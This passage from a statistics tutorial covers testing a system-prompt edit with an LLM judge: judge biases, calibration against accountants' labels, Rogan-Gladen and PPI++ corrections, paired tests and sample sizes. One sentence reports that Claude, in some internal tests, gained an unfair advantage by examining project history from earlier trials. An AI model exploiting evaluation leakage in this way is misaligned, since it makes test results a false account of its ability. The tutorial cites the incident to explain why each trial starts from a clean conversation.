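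One remedy is to estimate statistically how the judge's preference varies with the difference in length, and then predict its verdict for replies of equal length. This works badly if B's replies are nearly always longer, because there are few pairs of equal length to estimate from. The adjustment can also hide a real improvement, because telling the baker about the other eleven months takes at least a sentence.

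The developers can test the effect of length more cleanly with a third prompt, made by adding an instruction to version A to write about as much as B does. They then compare B with this third prompt. If B's lead is as large as it was over the original A, length isn't the explanation. If the lead disappears, the judge probably preferred B's answers because they were longer.

### What the judge should not see

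A model judge needs blinding as much as a human grader does. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled one reply as new, from 2025, and the other as old, from 1950, then swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices towards the "new" reply by 30 percentage points on everyday questions and 16 on creative writing. Gemini's choices shifted by 16 and 4 points. The judges' explanations never mentioned the labels. A follow-up, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), found that judges also favoured replies labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and replies labelled as expert over both.

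"Version A" and "version B" are much weaker hints than the years 1950 and 2025, but they are easy to hide. It matters more that the judge's explanations didn't mention the years, because this means a team can't rule out a bias just by reading the explanations.

The judge shouldn't see the new system prompt either. If the developers include version B's prompt in the judge call to explain what the assistant is for, the judge is likely to treat the instruction "If the user's plan has a serious flaw, say so first" as a standard for a good reply. This favours B regardless of the quality of its advice, because only B was given that instruction. In the florist's case, the judge may even reward B's needless warning.

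Giving the judge each reply's own prompt would be no better, because the judge would grade the two replies against different standards and the prompts would reveal which version produced each reply.

The judge still needs some background, such as the assistant's purpose and the rule about leaving certain subjects to a lawyer. The developers can provide this by giving it the relevant lines that both prompts share. The separate grade for following the new line needs its own call to the judge.

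### Questions the judge cannot answer

Hiding labels and controlling for length won't make a judge accurate on cases beyond its ability. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions on business and finance, and added 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 replies from six models as correct or incorrect. The researchers then asked model judges to pick the correct reply from pairs containing one of each.

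They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Reference given to the judge | Questions GPT-4o could answer itself | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o was poor at judging replies to questions that it got wrong itself. Giving it its own answer as a reference made its judgments worse, because it was then comparing the replies with a mistake. Giving it an expert's answer instead removed most of the problem.

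The reference answer has to be correct. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' agreement with the experts averaged 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with a deliberately wrong one. Agreement was 0.61 with model-written references that experts had verified and 0.69 with human-written ones, so checking references is more important than writing every one by hand. Checking is also necessary. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench and found that 15 were incorrect or had invalid reasoning.

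The bakery team's case notes serve as such a reference. To learn how much the judge depends on them, the developers can give the judge each user's message without the notes and ask what is wrong with the plan. If the judge misses a personal guarantee in a lease, an accountant should write the note for that case carefully and read some of the verdicts.

Notes for sound plans are harder to write, because no note can list every flaw a plan doesn't have. An accountant can still explain why a plan that looks risky is acceptable. For the florist, the accountant might note that she has six signed customers and needs no new equipment. Without this note, a judge that overestimates the risk of cancellations, as the assistant did, will approve the needless warning.

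Stronger judges can answer more questions, but they also have to grade stronger assistants. Developers can use human labels to correct some of a judge's errors. However, *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, combining its grades with human labels can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

### Trying the judge on altered replies

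A team can test a judge for particular biases by giving it pairs of replies where the team already knows which is better. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made such pairs by damaging one property of a reply and leaving the rest unchanged. They omitted required content, added an unsupported claim or inserted irrelevant material. They then chose the candidate judge that did best on its weakest kind of pair, because a judge with a good average can still miss one kind of damage.

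The bakery team could take 30 replies that name the flaw and make four altered copies of each. A good judge should prefer the original to a copy without the flaw, a copy with a groundless warning and a copy full of padding. It should declare a tie when the copy gives the same advice in a more confident tone. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Change made to the copy | Right verdicts out of 30 |
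|---|---|
| Flaw removed | 29 |
| Groundless warning added | 28 |
| Padding added | 13 |
| More confident tone | 26 |

The judge is right 80% of the time overall, but less than half the time on padding. The team could still use it to check whether a reply names the flaw, but shouldn't use it to choose between two prompts when one makes the assistant write more.

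## Checking the judge against people and correcting its errors

Altered replies can show that a judge favours padding, but not how often it is wrong about the assistant's actual replies. To measure that, the bakery team has people label some of the actual replies, called the calibration set, and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The arithmetic is simplest with one verdict per reply, so suppose a reply counts as good if it scores at least 75% on the rubric.

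### Collecting the labels

Five trials on each of the 200 held-out cases give 1,000 replies per version. The team picks 100 of those cases at random and takes one random reply from each version for each case. Two accountants each grade all 200 replies in shuffled order, without seeing the version, the judge's verdict or each other's grades. At three minutes a reply, this takes each of them ten hours. They discuss the replies they disagreed about and settle on a final label for each, but the team keeps their original grades too.

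The sample has to include replies from both versions of the prompt because the judge may be better at grading one than the other. It also has to be random, since the judge will seem worse than it is if somebody picks the replies whose verdicts look odd. The developers who edit the prompt shouldn't read any of these replies because they come from held-out cases.

The team should use replies from the development set to finish the judge's instructions before using the calibration set. If it rewrites them after seeing the judge's mistakes on the calibration set, the judge will look more accurate on those replies than it is on new ones, and the team will need new labels. The team should also run the judge on the calibration set exactly as in the main test, because a judge's verdicts can vary between runs. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency, and in *When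 Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. If the main test uses the majority verdict from three runs, a single run on the calibration set would measure the accuracy of a slightly different judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

The first step is to check how well the accountants' original grades agree with each other, because the judge can't be expected to match graders who disagree among themselves. The share of replies on which they gave the same verdict is a misleading measure when most replies are good, because two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they don't read the replies.

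Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each kept their own pass rate but assigned passes at random. If each passes 90% of replies, they would both pass 81% of replies and both fail 1% by chance, so chance agreement is 82%. The table shows two invented sets of 100 replies with the same raw agreement.

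| Replies | Both pass | Both fail | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly good | 82 | 2 | 16 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |
| Half good | 42 | 42 | 16 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |

In the first set, each grader failed ten replies, but they agreed on only two of those failures. If the accountants' grades look like that, the team should repair the rubric or the case notes before spending more time on the judge. If the accountants' kappa is reasonable, the team can calculate the judge's kappa with each of them. When those figures are close to the accountants' kappa with each other, the judge agrees with an accountant about as well as a second accountant would.

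High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a judge agrees with people on a share r of replies, it can still misstate a version's pass rate by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement on both versions, the judge could overstate one pass rate by ten points and understate the other by ten, so it could rank the versions wrongly if their true pass rates were less than 20 points apart.

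Kappa also has a weakness. It changes with the share of good replies, even when the judge is just as accurate on good replies and on bad ones. If a judge passes 90% of good replies and fails 80% of bad ones, its kappa with people is 0.70 when half the replies are good, but 0.39 when 95% are good. Its raw agreement with people, meanwhile, rises from 85% to almost 90%.

The two error rates behind these figures are more useful. A judge's sensitivity, q1, is the share of good replies that it passes, and its specificity, q0, is the share of bad replies that it fails. Youden's J combines them:

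J = q1 + q0 − 1

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad replies equally often. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and therefore a J of 0, even if it agrees with people 95% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends J for choosing between judges because J doesn't depend on the proportion of replies that are good. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranks judges in the same order as J.

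### From the judge's pass rate to the true one

Let θ be the true share of good replies from one version. The judge passes some replies correctly, a share θ·q1 of the total. It also passes some of the bad ones. Those make up 1 − θ of the replies, and the judge wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of them. Its observed pass rate is therefore

p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

The team knows p and wants θ. Multiplying out gives p = θ(q1 + q0 − 1) + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives

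θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimate in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Its denominator is Youden's J.

Suppose the judge passes 70% of version A's replies and 78% of version B's, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 for both. (All the figures about the bakery team's judge are invented.) Then

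θ(A) = (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 71.4%

θ(B) = (0.78 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ 0.70 = 82.9%

We can check the first result with 1,000 hypothetical replies from version A. About 714 are good, and the judge passes 643 of them. It also passes 57 of the 286 bad ones, for a total of 700 passes.

The judge's scores showed a gain of 8 points, but the real gain is 11.4 points. When the judge has the same error rates on both versions, the observed gap is always J times the true gap, which is why the lenient judge in the earlier example, with a J of 0.5, halved version B's lead. For a single version, this judge overestimates the pass rate when the true rate is below two-thirds and underestimates it when the true rate is above two-thirds.

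### When the edit changes the judge's accuracy

The calculation so far assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions, which the new line could easily prevent. Version B's bad replies include needless warnings to people like the florist, and those warnings sound candid and confident. The judge may pass many of them. Suppose it is still right about 80% of version A's bad replies but only 50% of version B's. The estimate for A stays at 71.4%, while B's becomes

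θ(B) = (0.78 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.50 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 70.0%

The apparent gain of 8 points is actually a loss of 1.4 points. If the team had measured the judge's accuracy only on version A's replies, the corrected pass rate for B would have been 82.9%, which is 12.9 points too high and less accurate than the raw 78%. Bad replies make up 30% of B's replies, and the judge passes 30 percentage points more of them than the team would have assumed, which adds 9 points to B's pass rate. The correction then divides by a J of 0.70, which turns the 9 points into 12.9.

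*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this failure on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the questions. Two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4, read each answer's reasoning with the final choice removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. Because the benchmark has an answer key, Fiedler could compare each estimate with the truth. The table's Rogan-Gladen estimates for both small models use error rates measured on Qwen's answers, as a team might do if it had labels for an old model but not a new one. The last three columns give Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

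| Subject | Judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | True lead | Raw verdicts | Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |

Gemma 3 was the better model in biology, but the raw verdicts put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction put it much further behind. The 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) excluded zero in every row for both methods. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. Applying Qwen's error rates to Gemma 3 treated those wrongly failed answers as real mistakes.

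Measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but didn't give a useful answer. With Mistral Large as the biology judge, the interval for Gemma 3's lead ran from −64 to +53 points. The interval is so wide because the correction divides by J, which was only 0.09 for Gemma 3, and dividing by so small a number magnifies random error. A J that low means the judge can barely tell Gemma 3's good answers from its bad ones.

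In the maths results, the difference in J between the two models was small enough to be due to chance, yet the shared correction still produced a false winner from what was practically a tie. A difference in J is therefore a reason to distrust a shared correction, but failing to find a clear one doesn't show that the correction is safe. Fiedler also found that a raw comparison on law questions was right by luck, because Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points and the two errors nearly cancelled.

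Fiedler compared different models, whereas the bakery team is comparing two prompts for the same model. The judge's accuracy may well differ less between prompts than between models. But the true difference between prompts is often smaller too, so a modest change in accuracy could still reverse the result. In the bakery example, B's lead disappears if the judge's specificity on B falls to 0.52.

To notice such a fall, the team needs enough bad replies from each version. Its 100 labels per version might look like this:

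| | Good, judge passes | Good, judge fails | Bad, judge passes | Bad, judge fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 64 | 7 | 6 | 23 |
| Version B | 63 | 7 | 15 | 15 |

The judge correctly failed 23 of A's 29 bad replies but only 15 of B's 30, a difference that is probably not due to chance. With 30 labels per version, the team would have only about nine bad replies from each and could easily miss that the judge is more lenient on B's. Overall agreement is a poor guide to this problem, because 78% agreement on version B doesn't sound alarming.

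The judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of request, since the notes for sound plans give it less information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimate that uses a judge's error rates and allows them to vary between groups of outputs. The bakery team could let the rates differ between flawed plans, sound plans and unrelated requests, but it would need enough labels in each group.

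### How uncertain the corrected figure is

A judge can grade thousands of replies, so the interval around its raw pass rate can be very narrow, but it may still miss the true rate. In a simulation in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few values where the bias happened to be small. Those intervals account for chance in the choice of test cases but not for the judge's mistakes.

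Lee and colleagues give an interval that also reflects the uncertainty in q1 and q0. Let n be the number of replies that only the judge graded, m1 the number of labelled replies that are good, and m0 the number that are bad. Then the variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate is roughly

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] ÷ J²

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of that on either side of the estimate. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments for small samples.) Running the judge on more replies shrinks only the first term. The other two shrink only when people label more replies, and a low J inflates all three.

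A team can also use the formula to decide whether to label more good replies or more bad ones next. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, with perhaps ten of each, to see which kind the judge gets wrong more often, and then splitting the remaining labels unequally based on the result. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than an equal split. This is harder with advice, because nobody knows whether a reply is good until an accountant has read it. The team could damage good replies to get more bad ones, but the judge might detect this damage more easily than the assistant's own mistakes.

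If accountants are going to label 100 replies anyway, the team could ignore the judge and report the share that the accountants passed. Lee and colleagues worked out when that is the better choice. Their condition implies that a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad replies must be right at least 85% of the time before the Rogan-Gladen estimate can beat human labels alone, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' replies, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

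### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine many verdicts with a few labels. The team takes the judge's pass rate on all the replies and subtracts the amount by which its pass rate exceeded the accountants' on the labelled ones. In the table above, the judge passed 78 of version B's 100 labelled replies and the accountants passed 70, so the judge's rate was 8 points too high. If the judge also passes 78% of the remaining replies, the estimate for B is 78 − 8 = 70%. This method doesn't use sensitivity or specificity, or divide by J.

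A refined method, PPI++, starts from the people's pass rate on the labelled replies and adjusts it using the judge:

θ = people's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other replies − judge's pass rate on the labelled replies)

If the judge passes a larger share of the other replies than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample was probably a little worse than average, and the estimate should go up. The number λ determines by how much, and the team calculates it from the data to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's verdicts are unrelated to quality, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is just the pass rate from the human labels, so a bad judge wastes money but does little harm to the estimate.

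Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods mathematically, in simulations and on real votes. For yes/no verdicts, they proved that PPI++ is as precise as any method of this kind can be in large samples, and that even the simple subtraction is more precise than Rogan-Gladen. They then used Chatbot Arena votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with between 414 and 494 votes per pair, and treated a random 10% as labelled. The 90% intervals for Claude's win rate had these average widths:

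| Method | Width in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 76 to 96 |

An interval 76 points wide is useless, and even 27 points is too wide to settle most arguments about a prompt. But these estimates relied on fewer than 50 labels each, and the judges were weak. GPT-5.2 had a J of 0.46 when Claude's opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.14 when it was Qwen3, although these figures are rough because there were so few labels. Intervals computed from the raw verdicts contained the true win rate nearly every time for one pair and never for some others.

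The experiments in these papers compared models, but the formulas also apply to the bakery team's figures. The next table assumes 100 labelled and 900 unlabelled replies per version. Its intervals are slightly too narrow because the calculation treats all the replies as independent, even though several answer the same message.

| Method | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge verdicts | 70% ± 3.0 | 78% ± 2.7 |
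| Human labels alone | 71% ± 8.9 | 70% ± 9.0 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 71% ± 10.2 | 70% ± 19.4 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 71% ± 6.7 | 70% ± 8.2 |

The raw verdicts look the most precise, and only they put B ahead. The Rogan-Gladen intervals are wider than those from the labels alone, so the team would do better to use just the labels than to correct the judge that way. PPI++ does gain some precision from the judge, but more for version A, where the judge is more accurate. Its interval for the change from A to B runs from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of about 9, so the team no longer has evidence that B is better, though it hasn't shown that B is worse.

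PPI++ needs separate labels for each version, and they must come from a random sample of the replies under test. Lee and colleagues showed that Rogan-Gladen stays accurate when the share of good replies differs between the calibration set and the test set, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. So if the team's only labels come from a batch of complaints, where most replies are bad, Rogan-Gladen is the safer choice. With a fresh random sample from both versions, PPI++ is better. In Fiedler's biology comparisons, PPI++ was the only method that put the right model ahead, but it estimated a lead of about 14 points when the true lead was 4.8, so no correction can fully make up for a judge that poor.

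Unlike the adjustment for length described earlier, these methods don't require the team to know why the judge is wrong. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested such an adjustment on Nectar, a collection with seven ranked answers to each prompt, where the higher-ranked answers tend to be longer. With the adjustment, the share of the top two answers that were correctly identified fell from 58% to 52%. The adjustment helped on LLMBar, where people's choices don't favour length. A team needs labels from people to know which situation it is in.

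### How many labels a judge can save

What a judge can save depends on the correlation ρ between its verdicts and people's labels, according to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. With unlimited verdicts, each label is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model, ρ² can't exceed one half, which gives the factor-of-two limit mentioned earlier. The factor was usually below two in practice. On MMLU and MT-Bench, it went higher only when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B.

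For version A, ρ² is about 0.48, so 100 labels combined with any number of verdicts are at most as informative as about 191 labels alone. For version B, ρ² is 0.20 and the limit is 124. Once the team has thousands of verdicts, more would add almost nothing, and it should pay for another day of an accountant's time instead.

The limit is looser when checking a reply is much easier than writing one. The case notes help here because the judge doesn't have to find the flaw itself. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the assistant, each human label could in theory be worth up to eight labels used without the judge. While the developers are still editing, the savings in labels are also a poor measure of the judge's value. They may try twenty wordings in a week, and a cheap judge can rule out the hopeless ones before an accountant reads anything.

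### Replies that deserve either verdict

Everything so far treats the accountants' final label as the truth. That works if their disagreements come from oversights, but sometimes a single careful accountant would accept either verdict. Suppose a user with a cheap lease and one good season gets a reply that calls her plan seriously flawed. The accountant thinks "good" and "bad" are both defensible but ticks "good" because the form requires a choice. The judge, also instructed to choose, answers "bad". The team records this as an error by the judge, although the judge may be no less accurate than the accountant.

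Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined this problem in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. They compared the usual forced choice with a form on which raters tick every answer they consider reasonable. The judge selected by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with the tick-every-answer form. In an earlier version of the experiment, on whether comments were toxic, Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight judges under forced choice but was actually the best. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first but actually performed 30% worse than Mistral Small.

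Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't solve this. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can't show how often raters found both answers reasonable, unless the instructions say what to do in that case. Their simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. The judge should have the same option and instruction. "Maybe" is different from the "cannot tell" option in the bakery team's judge prompt, which is for when the judge lacks information.

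The team then has to decide what a "maybe" is worth. Suppose the accountants sort the 100 labelled replies from each version like this:

| | Good | Maybe | Bad | Pass rate if "maybe" fails | Pass rate if "maybe" passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 68 | 6 | 26 | 68% | 74% |
| Version B | 64 | 12 | 24 | 64% | 76% |

Version A leads if replies rated "maybe" count as bad, and version B leads if they count as good. The right rule depends on what the assistant is for. The team may want to fail a "maybe" reply to someone about to sign a five-year lease, but pass one about an invoice. The team should write the rule down before anyone learns which version produced which replies.

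## Comparing the two versions: trials, sample size and uncertainty

The rule for "maybe" replies belongs in a short plan that the team writes before it runs the comparison. Someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a measure on which version B wins, and may sincerely believe that it was the important one all along. Scientists call this kind of advance plan a preregistration. The bakery team's might read like this (all the figures about the team's comparison are invented):

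> We will run both versions five times on each of the 200 held-out cases. The version with more good replies wins the case. The main measure is B's wins minus A's wins, divided by 200. The smallest gain worth having is 0.10. We will release B only if no reply invents a law and we can rule out a net loss of more than 0.15 on sound plans and on unrelated requests.

The plan includes a smallest worthwhile gain because a large enough test can detect an improvement too small to matter, and every extra line makes a prompt harder to maintain.

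Only the prompt should differ between the two sets of runs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and every setting. The same model may have materially different capabilities on different providers, and replies can vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests. A provider can also change its configuration without notice, so the team should run A and B in shuffled order in one session rather than on separate days.

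Each trial should start from a clean conversation. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the project history from previous trials. A short practice run on development cases will reveal faults such as truncated replies before the team uses the held-out cases. The team then hides the version labels and shuffles the replies before grading.

### Why both versions answer the same messages

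Some messages are harder than others whatever the prompt. If version A answered one set of 200 messages and version B another, B might win because its messages were easier. When both answer the same messages, most of that difference in difficulty cancels out. In symbols,

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the last term, the covariance, is large when the two versions do well and badly on the same cases.

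Suppose that each version answers each of 200 messages once, with these results:

| | B's reply is good | B's reply is bad |
|---|---|---|
| **A's reply is good** | 128 | 12 |
| **A's reply is bad** | 28 | 32 |

Version A succeeds on 140 cases and version B on 156, a lead of 8 percentage points. Treating the replies as two unrelated samples gives a 95% interval of −1 to 17 points for that lead. Pairing the replies by case, which requires no extra replies, narrows the interval to between 2 and 14 points.

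*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended paired analysis when few published scores for language models had error bars. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) calculated how many questions paired and unpaired formulas required for 40 comparisons from a public ranking of models. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

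### Working out the result

In the full comparison, B wins 90 cases, A wins 60 and 50 are ties. Score each case +1 if B wins, −1 if A wins and 0 for a tie. Then

net preference = (90 − 60) ÷ 200 = 0.15

variance = (90 + 60) ÷ 200 − 0.15² = 0.7275

standard error = √(0.7275 ÷ 200) = 0.060

95% interval = 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.060, or about 0.03 to 0.27

The sign test asks a simpler question. If the versions were equally good, each of the 150 cases with a winner would be like a coin toss, and B would win about 75 of them, with a standard deviation of 6.1. Its 90 wins are 2.45 standard deviations above that, which gives a p-value of about 0.014. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, between equally good versions. The normal curve is only an approximation here. *Lost in the Request*, a study of email assistants, gives the exact formula (the same calculation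 is called McNemar's test when each outcome is simply right or wrong), in which b and c are the two versions' numbers of wins:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) × (½)^(b + c), summed from i = 0 to the smaller of b and c

For 90 and 60, the exact p is about 0.018.

Bayesian methods can give the probability that B is better, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. If we assume beforehand that every win rate is equally likely, 90 wins to 60 imply a probability of about 99% that B would win most cases that have a winner. A p-value doesn't give this probability, though people often misread a p-value of 0.018 as a 1.8% chance that B is no better.

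So B is very probably better on this mixture of cases. The team can't yet say B is better by the 0.10 it wanted, because the interval starts at 0.03. These calculations also treat the grades as correct, so judge error adds further uncertainty. They count a case that B wins by five good replies to none the same as one it wins by three to two. Averaging each case's share of good replies would use more of the information, but the result would be a little harder to explain.

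### How many cases a smaller gain needs

The number of cases needed to detect a true net preference of δ is roughly

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. If a quarter of cases are ties, as here, the formula gives:

| True net preference | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 140 |
| 0.15 | 254 |
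| 0.10 | 581 |
| 0.05 | 2,347 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. With 200 cases, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a net preference of about 0.17, so a gain of 0.10 could easily go unnoticed. The team should do this calculation before the run, using the tie rate from the development cases. Kotawala warns against adapting the output of a calculator meant for unpaired samples. In one example, three of five formulas and tools gave a sample size of 515 after a common adjustment for pairing, when the correct size was 1,028.

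A result that barely reaches significance is also weaker evidence than it looks. Kotawala describes two models separated by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by approximation and 0.054 by the exact test. A release decision should not depend on which side of 0.05 such a p-value falls. The benchmark had about half the questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small.

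The formula also assumes that the team looks at the result once. If the team checks after every 20 cases and stops as soon as p drops below 0.05, it will declare a winner between equal versions much more than 5% of the time. Some methods allow continuous checking, but in Kotawala's analysis they roughly doubled the threshold a difference had to clear.

### More trials or more cases

Extra trials are cheap, since the team only has to run the model and the judge again, whereas an extra case needs an accountant's notes. But trials reduce only one of two kinds of noise. Miller's formula for the variance of the average difference separates them:

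variance = (ω² + σ²(A) ÷ K + σ²(B) ÷ K) ÷ n

Here n is the number of cases and K the number of trials of each version per case. The σ² terms measure how much replies to the same message vary, and more trials shrink them. The term ω² measures how much the true difference between the versions varies from case to case, and only more cases reduce its effect. With the values Miller uses as an illustration (ω² = 1/9 and each σ² = 1/6), 200 cases give:

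| Trials per version | Difference detectable 80% of the time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points |
| 2 | 10.4 points |
| 5 | 8.4 points |
| 10 | 7.5 points |
| Unlimited | 6.6 points |

Five trials on each of 200 cases produce 1,000 replies per version. If the team instead ran one trial on each of 1,000 cases, it could detect a difference of 5.9 points, which is smaller than it could detect with 200 cases, however many trials it ran on each.

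Extra trials can help more on real data than in this example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that in paired comparisons of models, the noise from repeated answers was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance without pairing or averaging repeated answers, by 8 with pairing alone, and by only 2 to 4 with both. Two prompts on one model are probably more alike than two models, so averaging may help the bakery team even more. But all of Wang's data came from tasks with correct answers, so the findings may not hold for advice.

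The best balance between more trials and more questions can also differ between kinds of request. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a summary by the US standards agency NIST, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83%. Models were less consistent across repeated attempts at the same question in the first set, while their performance varied more between questions in the second. More trials would therefore help more with the first set, and more questions with the second.

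NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. With enough trials, the team could learn almost exactly how B performs on these 200 messages and still be unsure how it would perform on messages from the next 200 customers.

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, because noise that could have been averaged out over repeated trials becomes a fixed difference between questions, which more trials can't reduce. The team would also be testing a setting that its customers never use.

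### Related cases and small samples

Cases from the same family tend to get similar scores, so two of them provide less information than two unrelated cases. Suppose the 200 cases formed 100 families of two, and the scores within a family had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1.5 times as large, and the interval around 0.15 would widen to between just above zero and 0.29.

Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that treating the questions on each passage as a cluster tripled the standard error. Clustering can also change conclusions. Kotawala found that MMLU-Pro was too small to reliably separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs among its top ten models. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

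The five replies to one message are also related, and treating them as five separate cases can make an interval too narrow by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) avoided this problem in a test that ran 40 tax cases five times each. It averaged the repeats within each case, then used a bootstrap. This method draws cases at random with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats the process many times to see how much the difference varies. The bakery team can do the same with whole families. Even with this analysis, the VAT paper describes its sample as a pilot.

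A bootstrap is unreliable when few cases change outcome between versions. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), fewer than ten cases changed outcome in 20 of 114 comparisons. If the few changes all go the same way, resampling them makes a chance result look like a stable average, so the exact test is safer.

The usual formulas for confidence intervals also fail for small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If version B answers all 40 unrelated requests well, the standard formula gives a success rate of 100% with no margin of error. The Wilson interval, one of the replacements Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 91% to 100%.

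A large gap can also turn out not to be statistically significant. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports acceptance rates, based on experts' criteria, of 9.5% for each of two research agents and 21.4% for a third. A paired test on the 70 prompts that all three answered found no significant difference between any two agents.

### Behaviour that must not get worse

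The rubric has five criteria for flawed plans and three each for sound plans and unrelated requests, which makes 11 possible tests. If the versions were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one test reaching p < 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each p-value would have to be below 0.0045. *C2-Faith* (2026) uses this correction to compare model judges. Holm's method is less strict: it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 11, the next with 0.05 ÷ 10 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that isn't below its threshold. In *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), 28 of 30 comparisons with a DeepSeek model passed the ordinary threshold and 26 passed under Holm's method.

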